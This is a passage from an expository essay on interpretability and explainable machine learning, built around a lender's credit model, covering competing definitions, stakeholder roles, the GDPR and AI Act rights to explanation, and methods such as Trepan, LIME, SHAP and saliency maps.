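A model with 500 rules is hard to interpret by definitions that consider the whole model, but easy by those that consider one decision. A refused applicant can therefore understand her refusal as well as she could if the model had three rules, while a regulator who needs to understand the whole model is much worse off.

Whether the network qualifies depends on whether the tree counts. The network fails all three of Lipton's levels, meets Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, and may or may not be explainable for Gilpin and colleagues, who set no minimum for completeness. All three lenders could therefore advertise an interpretable model and cite a published definition in support. Lipton reports that a real credit-scoring company, FICO, gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. The model's features are bands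 of familiar quantities such as debt ratio and the number of late payments, so it is probably decomposable. Whether anyone could work through it in their head depends on how many bands there are.

### The trade-off between interpretability and completeness

Gilpin and colleagues argue that the most accurate explanations are hard for people to understand, and that the easiest ones often have little predictive power. They recommend judging an explanation method by all the explanations it can produce, from the simplest to the most complete. Suppose the lender fits three surrogate trees, and the one with 4 questions matches the network on 85 per cent of loans, the one with 30 on 92 per cent and the one with 300 on 97 per cent. A rival method might do better with 4 questions and worse with 300, and comparing the methods at only one size would miss this.

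Gilpin and colleagues' other reason for wanting a range is ethical. People tend to favour simple explanations when they rate them, so a researcher who relies on such ratings may end up with a persuasive system instead of a transparent one, a warning the paper takes from earlier work by Herman. Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to present a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations, and worse if someone has optimised the description to hide undesirable features of the system. They still list gaining users' trust among the things an explainable model might do.

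This is a demanding standard for a lender. The lender could tell the applicant that the 30-question tree matches the network on 92 loans out of 100, but she wouldn't know where the mismatches lie, and they could be concentrated among people like her. The lender can and should check whether the tree and the network agree on her application before sending her anything. Even if they agree, the network may have refused her for a different reason. Gilpin and colleagues propose making more detailed descriptions available. That would help a regulator with time to study the 300-question tree, but it would do little for an applicant who couldn't see the limits of the short one. Taken literally, their principle would rule out many of the simplified explanations that companies might give the public to win its confidence.

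### Whether there is one concept to define

Lipton noticed that papers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He concluded that the term was ill-defined, rather than that everybody shared an unwritten definition, because the motives and techniques in the literature varied so much. He wants anyone who claims that a model is transparent to specify the kind of transparency and demonstrate it, and anyone who proposes a post-hoc method to name an objective and provide evidence that the method achieves it. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), also by Lipton, urges researchers to move past the word "interpretable" and decide which definitions to focus on.

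The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in "Against Interpretability" (2020). According to a summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, she argues that these concepts are neither intuitively clear nor technically implementable, and that people mostly want them as means to other goals, such as fairness or privacy. She thinks researchers should aim at those goals directly and stay open to different solutions. The COMPAS dispute gives her some support, since ProPublica found the gap in false alarms by counting outcomes, without seeing the formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already conceded part of her point, noting that once researchers had formalised criteria for fairness and privacy, research on both flourished without needing interpretability.

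Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) agree in *What is Interpretability?* that such problems have other solutions, but think the term should still be defined, especially since so many authors confuse it with related terms. They define interpreting as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. In their view, a neural network is explainable however large it is. Making an explanation more complicated makes it harder to understand, but it remains an explanation, just as a valid deduction stays valid when someone adds premises. The surrogate tree would then be an interpretation of an existing explanation, the network's full calculations. This view is consistent, but it makes "explainable" so easy to satisfy that the word no longer distinguishes between the lenders' models.

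In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) responds to the disagreement by treating explanation as relative to a purpose. On this account, XAI should provide instruments that explain a certain topic to a certain person for a certain goal, and an instrument is suitable if it serves that goal. Specifying the person is not enough, because the same person can have different questions. A loan applicant interested in machine learning might ask why the lender refused her and how its system works internally, and these questions need different instruments. Buchholz criticizes the EU's data protection regulation and the draft of its AI Act for not specifying which goal their transparency requirements were meant to serve.

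One of his examples shows why the purpose of an explanation matters even when the model is readable. Anne believes a lender turned her down because her salary is too low, but the digits of her salary were transposed in her application. If the lender had three rules and told her she had failed the one on income, she would have a correct account of the model but keep her false belief. To correct it, she needs to see the salary figure the model received.

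Anyone who defines interpretability relative to a purpose gives up the search for one property that all interpretable models share, and so concedes a good deal to Lipton and Krishnan. Krishnan's objection is still weaker for some purposes than for others. A lender can test for many kinds of unequal treatment without explaining anything to anyone, but it cannot help Anne find the mistake in her application, or help another applicant contest a refusal, without telling them something about how it reached the decision. For goals like these, understanding is part of what people want, and outcome statistics cannot provide it.

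### How the words are used in 2025 and 2026

Later authors kept proposing distinctions between the two terms. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) treats explainability as the broader concept, but notes that other authors equate it with interpretability or place both under transparency. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, proposes that explainability means giving an audience insights that meet a need, and interpretability is how far those insights make sense given what the audience knows. This is close to Tomsett and colleagues' version, and the survey itself describes the distinction as "not ideal".

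In one common usage, an "interpretable" model is one that people can read, and an "explainable" model is a black box with post-hoc explanations. Cynthia Rudin uses the words this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which argues for readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) makes the same distinction, although it calls interpretability an "ill-defined concept". It also uses the three levels that Lipton proposed ten years earlier, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

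Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the word "interpretability" for the study of models that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would call non-interpretable. They try to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper in this field, reports that even under strict causal criteria, several incompatible explanations can fit the same network's behaviour. These explanations may attribute different algorithms to the network or locate the same algorithm in different parts of it. One response the paper considers is to accept this and judge an explanation by whether it serves a stated goal, such as predicting or controlling what the network does.

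## What explanations are for and whom they serve

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* gives four reasons to explain a model. The first is to justify an output, so that the people concerned can decide whether it was fair and correct. The second is to control the model by finding faults in time to prevent harm. The third is to improve the model, and the fourth is to discover something about the world that the model has extracted from its data.

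The lender could have all four reasons. It might justify a refusal by pointing to the applicant's two missed payments. While checking the network, it might find that a blank income field is treated as an income of zero, and correct this before it affects more people. It might improve the network after learning that it misjudges self-employed applicants because no feature records how much their income varies. And it might discover that people who have just changed jobs repay more reliably than its staff had assumed. Discovery is the most demanding because what the network has learned about borrowers has to be true and the explanation has to describe the network accurately, whereas finding a fault requires only an accurate explanation.

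Researchers have not given the four purposes equal attention. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, writes that most of the effort goes into helping people assess whether an automated decision is justified, while control and improvement have tended to be secondary. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, agree about the imbalance and want to correct it. They distinguish explanations that serve people and their values from explanations used to check models, and argue that researchers have explored the second kind too little. They also think incompatible goals are slowing the field down.

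*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reports that many organisations say they want to give users insight into their models, but only their own developers actually use the methods. If so, much of the research meant to help people like refused loan applicants has instead helped the lenders' engineers.

### Nine goals and how often researchers state them

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues compiled a longer list of goals from the papers they reviewed, almost none of which fully agreed on what an explainable model should achieve. The table gives their nine goals, the audiences they consider most important for each, and the number of works they list under each. A work can appear under several goals.

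| Goal | What people want | Main audiences | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Information about the problem and about relations inside the model | Everyone | 111 |
| Transferability | To know a model's limits, and to reuse what it has learned | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Accessibility | To let non-experts take part in developing a model | Product owners, managers, people affected by decisions | 31 |
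| Confidence | To know whether a model is robust and stable | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | To see what affects a result and check it for bias | People affected by decisions, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that a model will act as intended | Domain experts, users affected by decisions | 9 |
| Interactivity | To adjust a model and interact with it | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 8 |
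| Causality | To find relationships that might turn out to be causal | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | To know what a model has stored about people | People affected by decisions, regulators | 1 |

The table covers 134 works, about a third of the contributions in the review. Informativeness is a goal in 111 of them and the only goal in 45. These counts overstate how much researchers agreed on a goal, because the category is so broad. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define informativeness as information that helps someone relate a model's solution to their own decision. But they then count nearly all the research on rule extraction under it, reasoning that rules give a simpler account of what a model does internally. Almost any explanation could meet that description. The high count therefore suggests that many researchers wanted a simpler account of the model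 and did not specify what anyone would do with it.

By contrast, people often name trust as the purpose of the whole field, but few of the listed works pursue it. Gunning's definition for DARPA's XAI programme refers to users who can "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* describes a field with substantial promise for improving trust and transparency. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that several authors consider trustworthiness the primary aim, yet they list only nine works under it and acknowledge that this is not a large share. Trust may be a better reason to fund a programme than to choose one way of extracting rules over another.

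"Trust" also has two meanings. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mean confidence that a model will act as intended, which depends a great deal on the model. Gunning's phrase is about the user, who should trust the system when it deserves trust and presumably distrust it when it does not. A lender could increase applicants' trust by sending a friendly letter, without changing the model. Researchers have since run experiments on whether explanations help people trust a model only when it is right, which is harder to achieve than trust in general.

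Some of the omissions from the listed audiences are surprising. Developers are not listed for fairness, although they would have to repair an unfair model. Nor are the people affected by a model's decisions listed for causality, although a refused loan applicant may well want to know whether paying off a debt would really make her a safer borrower. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do caution that a model learns only correlations, so an explanation of it can suggest a cause to test but cannot establish one.

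Only one work addresses privacy, even though explanations can affect it in two ways. They can reveal that a model has stored information about people that it should not have. They can also breach privacy themselves by leaking information about the training data to outsiders.

### Five audiences and six roles

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide the audiences into five groups:

- Domain experts who use the model, such as doctors or insurance agents, want to know whether they can trust it and to gain scientific knowledge.
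- People affected by its decisions want to understand their situation and verify that the decisions are fair.
- Managers and board members want to assess whether the company complies with regulations, and to understand how it uses AI.
- Data scientists, developers and product owners want to make the product more efficient and add new functions.
- Regulators want to certify that the model complies with the law.

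Tomsett and colleagues instead group people by their role in relation to the system. Creators build or own it. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions informed by those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people affected by those decisions, data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles at once. The most important addition is the data-subject, who doesn't fit any of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' five groups.

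In Tomsett and colleagues' loan application scenario, the creators are the lender's own developers or an outside company. They want to make the model more accurate, cheaper to run or less biased. Explanations of single decisions help them mostly in bulk, for instance when the same feature scores high in the attributions for several hundred wrong predictions. A partial dependence plot could also show them that approvals fall as income rises above a certain level, which would suggest an error in the data. Creators can use details of the network's internals that would be useless to most other people.

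The operators are the employees who deal with customers. They have to enter the right data and pass on the result, so a local explanation that scores each feature would serve them well. If it shows that a very low income accounts for most of the refusal, and the applicant has a payslip showing a higher one, the employee can correct the entry. That would have helped Anne, whose salary had two digits transposed.

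The operator can't change how the lender uses the output, though. The executors decide that, and in this scenario they are senior staff who may never meet an applicant. Suppose they refuse everyone whose predicted risk of default is over 10 per cent. Tomsett and colleagues say that executors want to make good decisions and that explanations of outputs could help them. This is convincing for a doctor who considers one patient at a time, but an executor who sets a policy for thousands of applicants would probably learn more from a global explanation, together with error rates for different kinds of borrower.

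The applicant is the decision-subject. She may be curious, want to challenge the refusal, or want a different outcome next time. To challenge the refusal, she needs to know which facts about her the lender used and how they affected the decision. To get a loan next year, she needs a counterfactual explanation, such as a statement that the network would have approved her with one missed payment instead of two.

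The data-subjects are past borrowers and anyone else whose records the lender obtained, which Tomsett and colleagues think is probably most people who use financial services. Many of them don't know this. An explanation of somebody's refusal would not help them; they need information about the training data and how the system uses it. They may also want to know what would happen if the lender deleted their records at their request. Deletion would immediately change a model that compares each applicant with the most similar past borrowers, but a neural network would stay the same until the lender retrained it, because its weights would still reflect the deleted records.

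The examiners work for the financial regulator or an ombudsman. They need a global explanation to check for patterns across applicants, and local ones to investigate complaints. They may also want to submit invented applications that differ in one feature and compare the results. Tomsett and colleagues add that when examiners investigate a past decision, an explanation generated later should be identical to the one given at the time. A lender that retrains its network every month would have to keep every version. It would also have to store the explanations or make them exactly repeatable, since LIME's random variations can produce different weights from one run to the next.

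### What a role leaves open

Suresh and colleagues object that schemes like this one confuse what people know with what they need. Creators supposedly need detailed tools for finding errors because they are experts in machine learning, but an auditor without that expertise might want the same detail. A doctor deciding which treatment to prescribe and a patient deciding whether to accept it can both count as executors, though their medical knowledge is very different. People in different roles also share many needs. Almost everyone, for example, wants to know whether a model is biased. And someone who stays in the same role may need different explanations after becoming familiar with the system.

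Suresh and colleagues also reject the usual alternative, a scale from novice to expert, because it ignores what people know from experience. Their framework distinguishes formal knowledge, which comes from study; instrumental knowledge, which comes from using tools; and personal knowledge, which comes from lived experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider surroundings in which people encounter the system. They describe people's needs separately, as long-term goals, shorter-term objectives that contribute to those goals, and the immediate tasks people carry out.

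Two refused loan applicants have the same role in Tomsett and colleagues' scheme, but they may need different explanations. Suppose one woman used to assess loans for a bank and can tell from a list of feature scores that the network gives unusual weight to recent credit checks. The other has never seen a credit model but has lived for thirty years in a district that lenders avoid. If the explanation mentions her address, she may recognise discrimination that the former banker would miss.

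The objection is correct, but roles are still needed. Suresh and colleagues applied their framework to 58 papers and found that it could consistently describe the people and needs in them. This shows that the framework is usable, but not that explanations designed with it help people more. A lender cannot learn every applicant's life history before writing to her, but it knows that it refused her. That is enough to determine what she is entitled to ask and which of the lender's interests conflict with hers.

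### Where the interests conflict

A lender, for example, may worry that applicants will game the score if its system is highly interpretable to them, as Tomsett and colleagues note. How serious this problem is depends on the features the model uses. An applicant who learns that her debts lowered her score and pays them off becomes a safer borrower as her score improves, so the lender loses nothing. But if she learns that the model uses her bank balance on the day of the application, she can borrow money from a friend for a day and raise her score without reducing her risk. Secrecy protects the lender here, but so would a better feature, such as her average balance over a year. Fear of gaming is therefore a stronger argument against disclosing a badly designed model than a well-designed one.

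The lender or its supplier may also regard the model as a trade secret. A single explanation reveals little, but a competitor could learn a good deal about how the model works by collecting thousands of them. In response, Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving each role a different level of access, with creators getting more information about the system's workings than anyone else. A regulator could then inspect the network, while an applicant received only the reasons for her own refusal. However, they observe that a system's owners ultimately decide how much of it to explain, so the applicant depends on a company that has good reasons to tell her little.

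Her interests can also conflict with those of past borrowers. Seeing three earlier applicants who resembled her and failed to repay might help her argue that her case was different, but she would be reading their financial records. Removing the names might not protect the borrowers, because job, town, income and debts together can be enough to identify someone. Tomsett and colleagues would withhold explanations of this type from people in some roles for that reason.

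### The applicant's claim under the GDPR

All of these conflicts except gaming came up in a case over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator turned down a woman, known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. She wanted to know why. As the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet Austria told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent also showed that she had very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

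CK relied on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 gives people a right of access to the data an organisation holds about them. Where the organisation makes automated decisions, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision permissible, the person has the right to human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Neither article contains the words "right to explanation". The closest wording is in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a fully automated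 decision.

Legal scholars disagreed about whether these texts created a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), held that the regulation would effectively create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that a recital helps to interpret a law but is not binding by itself, and that the legislators had left explanation out of the safeguards in Article 22. They read Article 15 as a right to learn in general terms how a system works, which a company could describe before making any decision. On this reading, a lender would have to tell an applicant that it considers income and debts, but not why it refused her.

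Guidotti and colleagues obscured the issue by misquoting the regulation as letting individuals obtain "meaningful explanations of the logic involved". The regulation has "information" where they wrote "explanations", and the dispute was about whether the required information has to amount to an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting explained nothing, though it was arguably information about the logic of its system.

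An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had infringed Article 15. The company still supplied nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged this decision in the city's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Its main argument was that the explanation serves people's right to contest an automated decision, which they cannot use properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision. The judges also compared translations of "meaningful", some of which mean useful or relevant and others important, and treated the meanings as complementary. Because they used recital 71 to support their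 interpretation of Article 15, they could accept that the recital is not binding in itself and still reach the conclusion that Wachter and colleagues had rejected.

The judges then said that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The company must explain the model even if it is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty as letting people understand which of their data the company used and how.

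The ruling requires an explanation to be both simple and accurate. Publishing all the weights of the lender's network would not be simple enough, and the surrogate tree might not be accurate enough, since the lender did not use it to make the decision. The judges did not consider surrogate models. A statement of how different data would have changed the result is more likely to be accurate enough, provided the lender obtains it by running the network on that data.

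The Court of Justice held that the right to check whether one's personal data are correct comes from Article 15's general right of access, not from its clause about the logic involved. Anne could therefore demand to see the salary figure the lender used, regardless of the type of model.

Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company does not have to give its secrets to the customer, but it must give the information that it considers protected to a regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see.

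The same procedure applies to other people's data. This became an issue because the Vienna court wanted CK to be able to verify what Dun & Bradstreet told her. The court's expert had proposed giving her the formula, the value she received for each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months. The list would let her check whether the company had treated her like everybody else, but it would also expose other people's data. A regulator or judge can make the comparison independently, provided they have the time and skill.

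An earlier ruling prevents companies from avoiding the duty by dividing the work. Otherwise, if one company calculated a score and another made the decision, the first could claim that it had decided nothing and the second that a person had decided. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court ruled in the SCHUFA case of 2023 that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. A lender whose staff seriously reconsider each case may still fall outside Article 22, and its applicants may then have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

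### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, even if the decision is not fully automated. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so people will probably use it mainly for decisions that a human helped make.

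The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For a loan this is the lender, even if it bought the model from someone else. A lender that can only send applications to a supplier and receive scores can explain what role the score played, for example that its staff refuse nearly everyone below a certain value, but it may be unable to explain what produced the score. Article 86 does not clearly require it to, since the "main elements of the decision" could mean the lender's own reasons or the features that affected the score. The GDPR's reference to the logic involved is more useful to an applicant who wants to know about the model.

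The right's start date is also uncertain. Before the Act was amended in July 2026, *Article 86* was to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the Act's timetable because technical standards and national authorities were late and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, moved to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new date concerns the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

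*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the postponement is limited to those three sections, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, more than a year before most of the other duties for the same systems. A lender could object that section 1 of Chapter III contains the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Until a court or the legislators settle this, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided the decision was automated.

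## The case for explaining a black box after it has been trained

If the lender's network has been making decisions for years, researchers who favour post-hoc explanation would keep it and study it from the outside. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives several reasons for preferring this to a readable model.

Supporters of explaining a model after training mainly cite accuracy. People can only follow a fairly small model, and some tasks may be too complicated for one. For example, a short list of rules would often misjudge whether a sentence expresses a positive opinion, because the vocabulary is huge and words change each other's meaning, as in "not bad". If a separate procedure supplies the explanations, the developer can use whichever model predicts best. Critics dispute that readable models are generally less accurate, but for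 some tasks nobody has a readable model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that many modern models, including large language models, have no known readable version, and that post-hoc methods are "often the only available tools" for understanding them. Cynthia Rudin, a co-author, had argued for readable models in 2018.

Post-hoc methods can examine systems that are already in use. A readable model that the lender adopts next year can't show why the network refused someone last year. Post-hoc methods can also find faults in a model that tests well. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and got 94 per cent of its test messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with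 either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored 89 per cent on the original test and 69 per cent on the web pages, so a developer who compared only the test scores would have picked the worse classifier.

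One explanation method can serve many kinds of model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on random forests, neural networks, linear models and others, and got the same type of output each time. If the lender replaces its network with a large collection of decision trees, its staff can keep reading the same kind of bar chart of feature scores, and it can compare the two models before switching. It can also change the explanation to suit the reader without changing the model. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one case in which 41 rules were too many, and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050.

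Many post-hoc methods need only query access, which is the ability to send the model inputs and read its outputs. A regulator could examine a vendor's model this way without seeing its weights. But these methods need hundreds or thousands of queries, so they are of little use to a refused applicant, who normally gets one answer to one application.

### A surrogate tree for the whole model

Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, builds the kind of surrogate tree that the lender showed its regulator. The network first labels the training records, and Trepan then looks for the question that best separates approvals from refusals. A question may combine several conditions, for example whether an applicant meets at least two of the following: income below €25,000, a missed payment last year, and less than a year in the current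 job. *Concept Tree* (2019), which develops a variant of Trepan, notes that single-feature questions would be easier to read but would make the tree much larger for the same fidelity.

Each answer leads to a new branch. Trepan decides which branch to extend next by multiplying the share of applicants who reach it by the share of them on whom the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 20 per cent of applicants reach, with 30 per cent disagreement, scores 0.06, so Trepan extends it before one that 5 per cent reach, with 50 per cent disagreement, which scores 0.025. Where there are too few real records, Trepan generates artificial ones that satisfy all the conditions above the branch. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 records, real or artificial, before choosing each question. It stopped extending a branch once the network almost certainly gave everyone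 there the same answer, and it stopped building the tree at 15 questions.

They tested Trepan on four data sets, covering heart disease, votes in the US Congress and two problems in recognising DNA sequences. Fidelity ranged from 86 to 96 per cent. On heart disease the network was 84.5 per cent accurate, Trepan's tree 81.8 per cent and a tree trained directly on the data 71.0 per cent. Trepan's trees beat the directly trained ones on all four data sets, although on one the difference could have been chance. The networks were tiny by later standards, with at most 40 units in their single hidden layer.

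These results support the post-hoc case in an odd way, because the black box helped produce a good readable model that could replace it. The network could label as many invented records as Trepan needed, and the resulting trees were only 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks. A lender in this position might as well use the tree to make its decisions, since the explanations would then be exact.

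### LIME

LIME approximates the network only near one applicant, on the assumption that even a very complicated model behaves fairly simply there, as a curved line looks straight over a short stretch. It fits a weighted sum to the network's scores for random variations on her record, counting closer variations more heavily.

LIME creates each variation by removing a random selection of the record's components, and it repeats this several thousand times. In a text the components are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels. In a loan application, removing a component might mean replacing the applicant's value with a typical one.

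Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a search for the best explanation ξ(x) of the output for x:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box and G is the set of simple models that LIME may choose from, in this case weighted sums. The loss L measures how badly a simple model g imitates f near the applicant:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

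The sum runs over all the variations. Each variation appears both as z, a full record that the black box can process, and as z′, a list of only the components present. The difference between the two models' scores is squared, so large errors count disproportionately. The closeness weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original record and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A variation at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance 0.02.

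The other term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Without it, the best imitation might use hundreds of components, too many for a person to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity for any sum with more than K components and to zero otherwise, so K is a strict limit. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with a standard statistical shortcut and then calculates their weights. With 5,000 variations, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining an output of the image classifier Inception took about ten minutes.

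Explanations of this form can't capture some kinds of behaviour. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", switching patches of the picture on and off will not reveal the reason, because every patch is sepia. The black box may also be too irregular for a weighted sum to approximate, even for cases similar to the applicant's.

### The wolves and the huskies

The best-known evidence for LIME is an experiment with a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

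The classifier was a logistic regression, which is often considered a readable model. But its inputs came from an inner layer of the Inception network and meant nothing to a person, so people couldn't understand the classifier from its weights. LIME could still describe it in terms of patches of the photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues claim this as another advantage of post-hoc methods.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, which were all right except for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches behind each answer, and repeated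 the questions. Three independent evaluators judged whether the students' reasoning mentioned the snow or the background.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is large, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that the students also became much more certain. But 17 of the 27 distrusted the classifier before seeing any explanation. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. And relying on snow is an easy fault to recognise, because snow isn't part of a wolf. If LIME showed that the lender's network gave a lot of weight to years in the current job, a reader would still have to work out whether that was a mistake.

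### Shapley values and SHAP

When the effect of one feature depends on another, it is hard to say how much each contributed. A large debt may matter little for one applicant and a great deal for another, depending on their incomes. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model, the players are the features and the payoff is the difference between an applicant's score and the average score.

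Suppose the lender's network gives applicants an average approval score of 0.40. The lender should expect a score of 0.55 if it knows only this applicant's income, 0.30 if it knows only her debt, and 0.35 if it knows both. Income's contribution depends on whether the lender learns it first or second, so the Shapley value averages its contribution over both orders.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
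|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 | 0.35 − 0.55 = −0.20 |
| Debt first | 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05 | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.10 | −0.15 |

The two averages add up to −0.05, which is the change from 0.40 to 0.35. Her debt hurt her more than her income helped her. The averages don't show that her debt hurt her twice as much once the lender knew her income.

For any number of features, the Shapley value φ of feature i is:

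φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. v(S) is the expected score when the lender knows only the features in S, so the second bracket is how much the expected score changes when the lender also learns i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this share is always 1/2, as in the table.

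Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a sum of one score per feature, and they asked for three properties. First, the scores plus a base value should add up to the model's output. Second, a feature missing from the input should get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score should not fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual settings, which they call heuristic, violate the first or the third, so its weights needn't add up to the output they are supposed to explain.

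This gives SHAP a stronger justification than most other methods have. It also takes a lot of computation, because a model with 20 features has more than a million possible sets S. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP avoids most of this work by testing a sample of the sets and fitting a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does. Unlike LIME, it gives the most weight to sets that contain almost no features or almost all of them, and with these weights the fitted sum yields estimates of the Shapley values. Faster versions exist for particular kinds of model.

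### Saliency maps

For images, a score for every pixel can be shown as a map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, get the scores from the network's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. In a linear model, the weight on a pixel shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular image a linear model can approximate it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient:

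w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at the image I₀

S_c is the network's score for a class c, such as "dog". Back-propagation computes the gradient of this score with respect to each pixel. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels. The map shows the size of each pixel's gradient and ignores its sign. A colour image has three values per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues use the one with the largest gradient. The method takes a single backward pass, so it is very fast. It requires the network's weights, so an outsider who can only send queries can't use it.

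Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe a slower method that uses queries. They slide a grey square across the image and record the network's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the network was most sensitive to the wheel.

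The two methods measure slightly different things. The gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a pixel, whereas the grey square covers a whole region. If a network is already certain that it sees a dog, a slight change to any one pixel may have almost no effect, even though covering the face would have a noticeable one.

### Choices that can change the answer

All of these methods leave decisions to the person who runs them.

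| Method | Access to the model | Main choices left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Trepan | Queries | Size limit; how to invent records |
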